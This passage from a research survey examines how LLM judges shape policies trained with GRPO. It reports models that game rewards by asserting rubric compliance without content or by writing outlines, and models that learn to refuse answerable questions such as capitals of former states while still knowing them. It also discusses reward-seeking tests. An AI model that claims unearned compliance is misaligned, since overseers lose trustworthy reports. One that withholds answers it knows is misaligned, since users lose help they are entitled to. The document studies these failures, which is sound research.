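A policy can also earn credit by saying that its answer is good. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on science questions that did this. The model first learned to imitate example answers from a larger model, which could see the rubric and was told to score as high as possible. The smaller model then trained with GRPO, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the trained model described the derivation without giving it and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to another model's answer that contained actual formulas.

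By step 600, a keyword search flagged claims of this kind in 75.2% of the model's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers under a stricter instruction to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content. The average score for all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Because the unflagged answers kept their original scores, the flagged ones must have lost an average of about 0.57.

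The judge could therefore recognise much of the missing content when its prompt told it to look. We can't tell how much of this came from the warning and how much from having to find quotations. Wang and colleagues used the stricter instruction only to regrade finished answers. A policy trained under it might have stopped making such claims or found something else the judge would accept.

They also trained a model that first learned by writing its own answers and using the probabilities that the larger model gave to each next token, rather than by imitating finished answers. They then trained it using GRPO with the same judge, but the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889. The fall was small mostly because the judge regraded so few answers, so it isn't evidence that the stricter instruction is fair to honest answers.

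The judge was equally lenient in both cases, so leniency alone can't explain why only one model learned to make these claims. Wang and colleagues suggest that the imitated answers already contained some such claims, which GRPO then reinforced. Their explanation fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a judge's flaw matters most when the starting model already produces answers that exploit it.

When the larger model wrote the example answers from instructions that no longer mentioned maximising the score, the smaller model learned a different shortcut. It wrote outlines, using bullet points to tell the reader to "discuss" or "provide" the required content. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

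### When false accepts don't spread

Models that get undeserved credit don't always learn to get more of it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write programs, using automatic tests instead of an AI judge. In the lenient condition, a program earned a reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, which let many wrong programs through. In the strict condition, it had to pass a separate set averaging 105 tests per task. Both conditions used the same starting model, tasks and training settings.

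After 400 training steps, Zhang tested both sets of models on new tasks with the larger set of tests. The strictly trained models scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely according to the analysis. The share of false accepts in the lenient condition did not grow during training, and in two other families of small models it stayed flat or declined.

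The difference may be that these errors had little in common. In the largest group of wrong programs that passed, all 55 were different. A gap in one task's tests rewards a bug that is no use in the next task, but a policy can end any answer by claiming to have met the criteria. If this explanation is right, the danger depends on whether the policy can reuse whatever earns the undeserved credit. However, the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training might give different results.

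### Is leniency the cause?

Mahmoud and colleagues' results don't establish that lenient judges produce worse models. All their judges received the same grading prompt, and the weak judge was a less capable model, not the strong judge with a lower standard. In medicine, the two judges differed mainly in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini made about twice as many false accepts and false rejects as GPT-OSS-120B, and both judges made roughly three false accepts for every two false rejects.

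A judge's net leniency is its false accepts minus its false rejects, or how many more criteria it passes than the panel does. For GPT-4o-mini this was 3.5 percentage points in medicine and 15.4 in science, compared with 1.6 and 3.1 for GPT-OSS-120B. If leniency drove exploitation, there should be more exploitation in science. The rate was higher in science throughout, but it rose by only 12 points, against 26 in medicine. The science rate started at 63%, so it had less room to rise, and with one run per judge and subject, chance could also explain some of the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, which would have been a more direct test because its net leniency in medicine was 36.1 points.

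A judge's general ability doesn't fully explain the results either. *QUBRIC* (2026) uses the same questions, rubrics and starting policy to compare training on rewards from a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a Claude Sonnet model. The three resulting policies were about equally good.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to separating leniency from ability, because they changed how the same small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, gave its verdicts. Two of the changes made the judge more lenient. When it gave its verdict before its explanation instead of after, the trained policy was better in all eight comparisons. When it assessed all the criteria in one call, the policy was worse in five of eight. A more lenient judge can therefore produce a better or a worse policy, depending on what else changes with its leniency.

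A clean experiment would use the same judge model, rubric, starting policy, questions and training settings, and change only the sentence in the judge's prompt that sets how strict it should be. It would need several runs per prompt, because one run can go well or badly by chance. Before training, the researchers would also have to test both prompts on a fixed set of answers with trusted verdicts. Habibullah and colleagues found that a ban on partial credit can make a judge stop grading altogether, and we would learn little about strictness from a policy trained only on zeros. During training, the researchers would track false accepts and false rejects separately, and an independent judge would compare the final policies with and without the rubric.

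Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) comes closest. It kept the same judge and prompt but changed the judge's cutoff. Its Llama model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training at the lenient default cutoff, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

Liu and colleagues kept the same judge and an improved rubric, but added a program that gave the lowest possible reward to any query that copied six words in a row, or a range of dates, from the profile. With GRPO, this raised the independent judge's average score from 0.559 to 0.706. The starting model had scored 0.595, so training without the program had lowered the score. Two other training algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++, reached 0.688 and 0.702 without the program, so how much harm a lenient judge does may also depend on the algorithm.

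## What models learn from judges that reject too much

A policy can often get around a false reject by changing the form of its answer, as Egashira and colleagues found with arithmetic. But rewording won't help if the judge rejects the only right answer, such as "Belgrade" for the capital of Yugoslavia. If the policy earns some reward for saying "I don't know", it will do better by refusing to answer.

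### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer earns 0, and "I don't know" always earns 0.5. The judge accepts right answers at a rate s and wrong answers at a lower rate f. If the model has a probability q of being right, its answer earns q × s + (1 − q) × f on average. This is more than 0.5 when

q > (0.5 − f) / (s − f)

A perfect judge accepts every right answer and no wrong ones (s = 1, f = 0), so the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose instead that a lenient judge accepts 95% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. The model should then answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. For a strict judge that accepts 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, this threshold is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should therefore give it to the lenient judge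 and withhold it from the strict one. If a judge accepts fewer than half of right answers, the threshold is above 1, and even a model that is certain should say "I don't know".

C. K. Chow published the general rule in 1970. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rewards of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which give a threshold of λ / (1 + λ). *TruthRL* (2025) uses λ = 1, and *TIAR* (2026) derives the threshold of 0.5 for that reward. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer are the same scheme shifted and rescaled, which makes no difference to GRPO.

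GRPO can also cancel a harsher penalty that a developer wants to keep. Che and colleagues show that when a policy refuses almost every time, a group rarely contains more than one answer. If that answer is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives it the same advantage whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. The policy learns as if the penalty λ were 1, so the confidence threshold for answering moves to 0.5.

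### Making one judge stricter

Yue and Vance used rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 in 814 training runs with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". Each run trained a model with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one collection (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open), then tested it on about 750 others.

The main judges were open models of about the same size as the policies. Each saw a question and an answer, without a reference, and gave a probability that the answer was right. With the default cutoff of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 80% of the untrained Llama's answers on PopQA. Yue and Vance raised the cutoff until the judge accepted as many answers as were correct by the answer key, then 50%, then 35%. Changing the prompt had much less effect. When they told the judge to accept an answer only if it was fully correct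 and the judge was certain, it still accepted 76%.

The table shows the results for Llama with this judge. The acceptance rates are for the untrained model's answers to the training questions, and applying the formula to them gives the threshold. The last three columns show results on new questions after training. The reward there uses the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts, and 100 means every answer is right.

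| Cut | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Threshold | "I don't know" | Wrong answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 87% | 49% | 0.03 | 1% | 18% | 81.7 |
| Matched to answer key | 74% | 18% | 0.57 | 26% | 6% | 81.0 |
| Accepts 50% | 58% | 6% | 0.85 | 48% | 2% | 74.3 |
| Accepts 35% | 44% | 2% | Above 1 | 61% | 0.4% | 69.0 |

The untrained model scored 80.7, so the two strictest cuts left it worse off than no training at all.

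The formula predicts the direction of the change but not its size. At the strictest cut, it implies that no answer is worth giving, yet the trained model still answered 39% of questions. Yue and Vance also tested an expected-reward rule, but at this cut it explained the differences between judges less well than predicting the average would. The formula assumes that a judge is equally likely to reject any right answer, whereas these judges accepted most right answers to some kinds of question and rejected most to others.

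### What the lenient judge taught

With the default cutoff, the judge rewarded many wrong answers, and the model mostly memorised them one at a time. On training questions, the judge that had trained a model rewarded that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges would have. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

Yue and Vance also built a grader that rewarded a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. But when a grader rewarded long wrong answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions too, in all eight runs. A policy can give a long answer to any question, just as it can claim to have met any rubric.

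Training on correct verdicts about single answers also taught models little that carried over to new questions. Models trained with the answer key, or with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, were about as good at choosing which new questions to answer as the untrained model could be by sampling 32 answers to each and abstaining where those answers disagreed most. A better-informed grader added only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

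The lasting effect of the lenient judge was that Llama never learned to abstain. It refused 1% of new PopQA questions, compared with 10% after training with the answer key. A larger reward for "I don't know" made little difference. Yue and Vance raised it to 0.85 and stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because the division would have cancelled the change. By the formula, Llama should then have answered only when it was about 95% sure, but it refused just 5% of questions. It gave 26 wrong answers per hundred, against 16 for a model trained with the answer key and the same reward for abstaining. Each figure comes from only one or two runs.

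### Eleven rejected answers

Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After training with the Qwen judge at the 35% cut, it responded "I don't know" in all six runs. It also stopped answering for the Ottoman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, but it still gave the capitals of Kazakhstan and the United States.

Yue and Vance noticed that the judges rejected many right answers about former states. Before testing any model or judge on them, they listed 270 former and 65 present-day states, none of which appeared in the training questions. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously named correctly and 1% of the present-day ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 82% and 4%. With three other judges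 at the same cut, Llama refused to name 89–94% of the former capitals and Qwen2.5-7B refused to name 53–64%.

The training set contained 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected them because its cutoff was above 98%, not because it rated them as likely to be wrong. For example, it gave "Rome", for the Roman Republic, a 96% chance of being right. On TriviaQA, the judge could correctly answer 67% of the questions where it rejected a correct answer from Llama.

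### Is strictness alone enough?

A model that refuses most questions will refuse some about former capitals, however the judge scores them. To measure this effect, Yue and Vance trained models with the answer key but rejected right answers at random, and compared models that abstained about equally often. With random rejections, Llama refused 50% of the former capitals it had known and Qwen2.5-7B refused 19%. Strictness alone explains a substantial part of Llama's refusals on former capitals, but not all of them, and it doesn't explain why Llama kept answering questions about present-day capitals.

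The next step was to take the judges out of training. Yue and Vance recorded which training questions a judge had rejected and used the list as a fixed grader. A copy of the Mistral-Nemo judge's rejections made Llama refuse 96% of former capitals, about as many as the judge itself had (94%). They then moved the rejections to other questions:

| Where the right answers are rejected | Former capitals Llama refuses | Present-day capitals Llama refuses |
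|---|---|---|
| Same questions as the Mistral judge | 96% | 5% |
| Arbitrary questions, same number | 95% | 60% |
| Whole kinds of question, but no capitals | 0% | 0% |

Llama stopped answering questions about both groups of capitals when the grader rejected answers to arbitrary questions. It still answered both when the grader rejected answers to other kinds of question, although it refused 72% of new questions overall. The model seems to stop answering one group but continue answering a neighbouring one when the grader rejects training answers from the first group and accepts those from the second.

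For a model to learn to refuse a group of questions, it also has to be able to recognise the group from the question. In another test, Yue and Vance rejected 80% of right answers to certain kinds of question, and the models refused new questions of those kinds 39 percentage points more often. Rejecting 50% raised refusals by only 10 points. When they rejected answers to a random half of the questions of every kind, the effect on new questions was close to zero, because the models couldn't tell which half a new question would have belonged to.

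### Changing twelve verdicts by hand

The most direct test changed only the twelve former-state answers. Yue and Vance kept the rest of the Mistral judge's list and rejected none, four, eight or all of the twelve. The graders therefore differed on at most 12 of 750 training questions. They trained two models with each grader:

| Rejected, out of twelve | Former capitals Llama refuses | Former capitals Qwen2.5-7B refuses |
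|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

With every grader, the models refused 62–71% of new questions overall but at most 6% of questions about present-day capitals. One Llama run lost 54% of the former capitals even though the grader rejected none of the twelve, while the other lost 9%, so very strict graders can also do this kind of damage by chance.

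A cleaner comparison used a more lenient grader, which copied the Qwen judge at the cutoff that accepts as many answers as the answer key. Three Llama runs refused 0%, 1% and 13% of the former capitals when the grader accepted the twelve answers, and 79%, 93% and 100% when it rejected them. This is strong evidence that the false rejects caused the loss, since the grader was otherwise the same and was not especially strict.

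The results also show that the model doesn't learn whether answering or abstaining scores higher on each kind of question. With four of the twelve answers rejected, answering all twelve scores an average of 8/12, or 0.67, compared with 0.5 for abstaining. Llama still learned to refuse 85% of the questions about former capitals, probably because it had learned to refuse other questions and generalized to these.

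A trained model could also be more extreme than its judge. At the 35% cut, the OLMo-2 judge rejected 84% of the former capitals that Llama had answered correctly and 46% of the present-day capitals. After training, Llama refused 89% of the former capitals and 5% of the present-day ones. It refused 62% of the former capitals that this judge would have accepted. Qwen2.5-7B was less extreme and usually refused a smaller share of former capitals than its judge rejected.

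### The model still knows the capitals

To find out whether Llama had forgotten the capitals, Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" while it wrote its reply. If it refused in other words, they blocked those too, up to five times. Llama then gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about, and 87% of its answers were the same as before training.

Models trained with the Qwen judge at the 35% cut lost only 1.8 percentage points of accuracy across all new questions when they had to answer, so training had mainly changed whether they answered.

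Knowledge did disappear in some runs where the model refused everything. On NQ-open, the answer key itself was too strict. Matching against its short reference answers rejected 37–39% of the answers that a fuller check counted as right. These false rejections affected all kinds of questions, and in four of six Qwen2.5-7B runs the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. These four models were right only 4% of the time when Yue and Vance forced them to answer, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

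### Why the usual totals hide the loss

Only 11 of the 750 new PopQA questions asked for a former capital that Llama knew. If it refuses all 11, its share of right answers falls by about 1.5 percentage points. Its true reward falls by half as much, because each refusal still earns 0.5. Random variation between runs can easily hide changes of that size.

The abstention rate can even change in the wrong direction. In the lenient version of the twelve-answer experiment, the models that kept the former capitals refused 8% of new questions overall, compared with 6% for those that lost them.

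Compared with random rejections, strict judges mostly changed which questions the models refused and hardly changed how many. At the 35% cut, across the three collections, models trained with a judge withheld 25.5 answers they knew per hundred new questions, while models trained with random rejections withheld 26.6 at the same overall abstention rate. The judges' models withheld more former capitals but fewer answers of other kinds. For example, on a later set of questions about people's occupations, training with judges led Llama to withhold 56% of the answers it had been sure of, compared with 95% for random rejections.

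These totals could lead a developer to choose a harmful cut. With the Qwen judge, moving from the default cut to the one matched to the answer key reduces Llama's wrong answers from 18% to 6% of questions and lowers true reward by less than one point. But it also raises the share of known former capitals that Llama refuses from 0% to 42%, averaged over five runs that ranged from 10% to 68%. The effect also depends on the judge. At the same kind of cut, models trained with the Gemma and OLMo-2 judges lost only 3% and 7% of known former capitals to refusals.

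Average reward can rise while a policy learns to refuse everything. In the cases that Che and colleagues analyse, the policy starts with a negative average reward because it gives many wrong answers. As it learns to refuse, the average climbs towards zero, and the training curve looks like steady improvement.

### A vote of five judges

A majority vote would help if different judges rejected different right answers. Yue and Vance combined five judges from different developers and set their thresholds so that the majority accepted 35% of answers. The vote was better than any single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. Llama refused 95% of the former capitals it had known, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 85%.

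The vote failed because the judges' errors overlapped. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* similarly reports that the errors of nine leading models overlap so much that together the models provide about two independent votes.

Judges can also wrongly accept the same answers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found 30 harmful answers that a commercial safety judge had confidently passed. Another safety model, Llama-Guard-3, missed 15 of them. It would have missed about three if the two judges' errors were independent.

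A vote at the same strictness therefore offers little protection against an error the judges share. A looser vote might do better. Yue and Vance relaxed the cuts until the vote accepted as many wrong answers as a single judge did at its 50% cut. The vote then rejected only two to four of the twelve, but they did not train a model with it.

### How far the result reaches

Models also lost answers to questions that weren't about former capitals. Yue and Vance tested their trained models on 2,569 new PopQA questions, including some that asked which country a place is in. They looked at questions that the untrained model had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples. At the 35% cut, Llama refused 83% of the country questions in this group after training with judges, 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. At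 the cut matched to the answer key, however, training Llama with judges did no more damage on these questions than training it with random rejections.

Yue and Vance also repeated their main measurements in 446 runs with three smaller models. On TriviaQA, the judges' rejections affected the models' answers to new questions in the same direction but more weakly. Nobody else seems to have published a replication.

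All the main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters giving answers of a few words. Training was light, using LoRA and a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point. Without the penalty, the models changed between 22% and 94% of their answers to new questions, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by half. The finding that models keep their knowledge may therefore not hold for heavier training.

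The judges were also strict because of a high cutoff score rather than a harsh prompt, which might lead a judge to reject different answers.

### Refusals on other tasks

In experiments on other tasks, models also refused questions they could answer, although the severity came from a penalty for wrong answers rather than a judge's false rejects. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school maths problems, which it initially got right about 70% of the time when it answered. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −λ, and "I don't know" 0. With λ at about 9.4, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the model is right more than 90% of the time. Both runs ended with the model refusing at least 99% of new problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

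When the penalty λ is about 2.9, answering increases the expected reward only if the model's accuracy is above 75%. The model started below that, but training raised its accuracy past 75% within 40 steps, and it still answered 94% of problems at the end. Under the harsher penalty, its accuracy rose to 77–80%, well short of the 90% it needed, and it stopped answering. A severe penalty can therefore end learning before the model is accurate enough to benefit from answering.

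Che and colleagues show how refusals can spread from hard questions to easy ones. They trained models on a mixture of short questions that the models usually got right and others that the models usually got wrong. Within ten steps, the median probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B would answer an easy question fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

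Once refusals dominate, training does little to reverse them, because the policy rarely produces the answers that would earn more reward. *KARL* (2026) describes this collapse as irreversible, since groups in which every reply is a refusal have no differences in reward. A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't necessarily help. In the type of policy that Che and colleagues analyse, the penalty's pull towards answering fades along with the reward signal as the probability of answering approaches zero. But the collapse isn't always permanent. In their one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model began answering many easy questions again after more than 6,000 steps.

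A verdict other than "I don't know" can spread in the same way. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to say whether a short program was correct or buggy. Saying "correct" earned a small fixed reward, and saying "buggy" earned more if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. When they made this second reward very large, training reduced the share of correct programs that the models called correct from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. Calling a correct program buggy never earned anything, so the models must have learned the habit from the buggy programs.

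When there is no option to abstain, false rejects mostly slow learning. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct sum if the reply was in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B added repeated English words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. But natural errors can do lasting harm. *TinyV* (2025) finds that false rejects are common in training with rule-based maths checkers. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model scored 51.82 after training with such errors and 54.46 after training with them repaired.

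Judges can also reject right answers much more often on hard problems than on easy ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy that could abstain might learn from such a checker to give up on hard problems it can solve, but nobody seems to have tested this.

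Yue and Vance tried to extend their work to open-ended requests, some harmless and some harmful, from ten categories. They had two judges score the untrained models' replies. The judges' rejections of harmless replies did not concentrate in any category, so Yue and Vance had no lost category to look for and trained no models on this task.

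## Whether a trained model takes over its judge's standards

Training with a flawed judge changed how models answered. Some learned to claim that they had met the rubric, and others stopped naming the capitals of former states. This doesn't show that they adopted the judge's standards. When Yue and Vance forced Llama to answer, for example, it could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give.

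### Three outcomes that earn the same score

Suppose a judge gives higher scores to medical answers that list every possible cause of a symptom, and a model trained on those scores starts to write long lists. The model may have adopted the judge's standard, so that it also treats complete lists as better medicine in other writers' answers. It may have learned only a habit of writing lists, because they earned points in training. Or it may have learned to please its grader, and write lists only when the context suggests a grader that rewards them.

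The judge would give all three models the same score, but they should behave differently in other situations:

| Test | Adopted the standard | Surface habit | Pleases its grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model marks other people's answers | Gives complete lists higher marks | Marks as it did before training | Marks as it expects its own grader to want |
| A question where the judge would prefer a short answer | Short answer | Long list | Short answer |
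| The model learns that its new grader dislikes lists | Long list | Long list | Short answer |

No single test separates all three, and a real model could be a mixture of them.

A model can adopt more of its judge's standard when the rubric leaves more for the judge to decide. *QUBRIC* distinguishes criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading from criteria that rely on the judge's own knowledge. The criterion "The response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" contains that knowledge, so the judge only has to check that the explanation is there. If the criterion asks for "a scientifically accurate explanation", the judge has to decide what is accurate. A model trained on criteria of the first kind mostly learns the rubric writer's standard, whichever judge applies it.

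### One rubric, five judges

In *Judging the Judges* (not the essay-marking study of the same name), Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) gave each judge a good deal of discretion by having it rate the whole answer once against an unweighted list of criteria. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO on the same medical questions and rubrics, and changed only the judge. They then tested the trained models on the English part of HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. To check the results, they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regrade most of the same answers.

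| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Average length in a shorter test (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 | – | 1,610 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 3,016 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | – | 4,742 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 4,260 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 3,869 |

The gap between the best and worst judges (0.043) is about as large as the gain from training with the worst one (0.039). Each judge was used in only one medical training run, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

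The model trained by GPT-4o-mini ties with the one trained by DeepSeek when GPT-4o-mini grades both, but the DeepSeek-trained model scores higher when GLM grades them. The score of a model trained by the larger GPT-4o dropped even more when GLM took over the grading, from 0.335 to 0.285. Training by a GPT judge therefore seems to have produced answers that GPT judges in particular score highly. The models may have adopted a GPT standard of quality, or they may have learned habits that GPT judges reward, since either would raise GPT-4o-mini's scores more than GLM's.

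The answer lengths look more like a habit. All four trained models with reported lengths wrote much longer answers than the untrained model, and 97% of the GPT-OSS-trained model's answers reached 4,000 characters, roughly the limit in the shorter test. That model scored 0.208 there, below the untrained model's 0.266, but 0.322 in the main test, which allowed much longer answers. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues penalised length during training with GPT-4o-mini, the average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters. The score in the shorter test was 0.314, compared with 0.296 without the penalty, so the extra length had done little to raise it.

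Other models have scored well with their own judge and badly with another, as Mahmoud and colleagues' models did under the weak judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained by small judges all eventually earned very high rewards. But when the much larger GPT-OSS-120B graded them, the scores of models trained by judges that didn't reason before scoring had fallen very low. Models trained by reasoning judges scored higher, but their scores also declined. An outside grader's scores can reveal this problem, but they can't show whether a model has adopted a poor standard or learned tricks that satisfy one.

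None of these comparisons isolates severity, because the judges also differ in ability and in what they reward. GPT-4o-mini seems to be lenient. In later runs that paired it with a newer DeepSeek model, the two judges disagreed strongly on a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. For example, one rubric required an answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer said overriding it could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. GPT-4o-mini's leniency might explain why the model trained with it did worse under GLM than the one trained with DeepSeek, but so might any other difference between the two judges.

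### Combining two judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues also trained models with two judges at once. Simply averaging the ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek gave a score of 0.307, between the scores from training with each judge alone. Their own method, RaRE, changes the average in two ways.

RaRE gives more weight to the judge whose rating is more certain. A language model assigns a probability to each possible rating from 1 to 5, and RaRE uses these probabilities to calculate an average rating and a variance for each judge. The judge's weight is 1 / (1 + variance). If one judge puts all its probability on 4, its variance is 0 and its weight is 1. If the other splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, its average is 3, its variance is 4 and its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.2) / 1.2 = 3.83, instead of the plain average of 3.5.

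RaRE also ignores answers on which the judges disagree strongly (by more than 1.2 points in the medical runs). It replaces the reward for such an answer with the average reward of the remaining answers in the group, which makes the answer's advantage zero.

With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, the weighting alone gave 0.330, slightly below either judge on its own. Adding the rule about disagreement raised the score to 0.364, the best result in the study. This model also scored highest under GLM, at 0.355. On a set of difficult science questions, the full method scored 0.412, against 0.406 for the best single judge, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

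The medical result may depend on a lucky choice of limit. On one half of the test questions, a limit of 1.2 points gave a score of 0.365, but a limit of 1 point gave 0.235, lower than the untrained model's score on the full test. The model trained with the 1.2-point limit scored almost the same on the other half (0.362), so its result holds for new questions, but a second training run with the same limit might not do as well.

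A difference in severity can also trigger the rule unnecessarily. If one judge always rates 1.5 points lower than the other, every answer exceeds the limit, even though GRPO would have cancelled the constant gap. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that when only the stricter judge has detected a dangerous mistake, ignoring the answer discards that warning.

### Traits that pass through scores alone

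A judge might also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the work it scores. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training small models to write lists of made-up words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model that either had a prompt such as "You love elephants" or had been fine-tuned to prefer an animal. The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list, which measures how likely the judge would be to write that list itself, rather than a rating. The model in training saw neither the judge's prompt nor anything the judge wrote. A filter gave the lowest reward in the group to any list that contained the animal's name.

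Kim and Choi paired each training run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. They compared how likely the two trained models were to name each animal as their favourite. The comparison matters because training with any judge changes these probabilities, usually by more than the choice of animal in the judge's prompt does.

The experiment had 48 versions, covering two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two versions produced too few valid lists to use. The student's preference reliably moved towards its judge's animal in 18 of the other 46, and reliably moved the other way in none. The effect is small. If one student is equally likely to name a sloth or a lemur, its twin trained by the sloth judge would typically name the sloth about 52% of the time. Kim and Choi had students write out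 actual answers in 12 versions. In two of these, the choice of animal seemed to move towards the judge's by less than a percentage point, but neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The preference can travel this way because a model uses the same weights for everything it writes. Training on one text slightly changes the probabilities of others. For one update, the change in preference is roughly

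learning rate × the sum, over all lists, of advantage × k

where k measures how strongly making a list more probable also favours one animal's name over the other's. In the word experiments, judges gave slightly higher scores to words that shared letters with their animal's name. When those lists also had a positive k, rewarding them made the name more likely.

Kim and Choi then changed the scores in two of the 18 versions, with eight pairs of runs each. In one test they replaced the eight scores in a group with evenly spaced values from −3.5 to 3.5, keeping only their order. In another they split each reward into the part the two judges shared and the part on which they differed, then removed or doubled the difference. The table shows the average movement towards the judge's animal. A value of 0.035 is typical of the 18 successful versions.

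| Reward | Made-up words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.073 | 0.089 |
| Order only | 0.060 | 0.095 |
| Difference between judges removed | −0.034 | 0.004 |
| Difference between judges doubled | 0.118 | 0.045 |

Removing the difference between the judges' scores removed the effect, which is strong evidence that the difference causes it. Keeping only the order of the scores did not detectably change the effect. This fits the earlier algebra, in which a bias that changes the ranking survives GRPO. Doubling the difference seemed to strengthen the effect for words and weaken it for numbers, but neither change was statistically reliable. So we can't tell from this experiment whether the effect grows as the judges become more different.

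The students may have learned an association with the animal rather than the judge's preference for it. Kim and Choi changed the judge's prompt from "You love" an animal to "You hate" it in six versions, and in three of them the student still moved reliably towards the hated animal. The animal's name in the judge's prompt seems to matter more than the attitude expressed towards it.

The effect also seems to need a judge closely related to the student. With judges from another model family, Kim and Choi found no reliable transfer in any of the 46 versions. They also found none with larger judges, even from the student's own family, though they tried those in only eight versions. These judges also favoured lists related to their animal, but the lists were different and didn't move the student's preference in the same way.

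Four further versions bear most directly on severity. One judge's prompt said that the judge loved being harsh, and its twin's said that it loved being gentle. The Qwen student became more likely to describe its own manner as harsh after training on either lists of words or lists of numbers. The word lists gave the clearest result, but the choices implied by the student's probabilities moved by less than one percentage point. The Llama student showed no reliable change. In similar tests with other traits, some students moved in the opposite direction. For example, one student whose judge loved rudeness came to describe itself as more polite. Kim and Choi didn't ask any of these students to mark work, and a model that calls itself harsh may still give generous marks.

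### Learning to please the grader

A model that has learned to please its grader should change its behaviour when it starts to believe the grader wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this prediction to test early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training.

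Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and chose the style that users wanted. The researchers instead fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded a certain style of code and that users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If both copies follow the grader, they will write in different styles.

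The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with another party's. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that other parties shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to help users.

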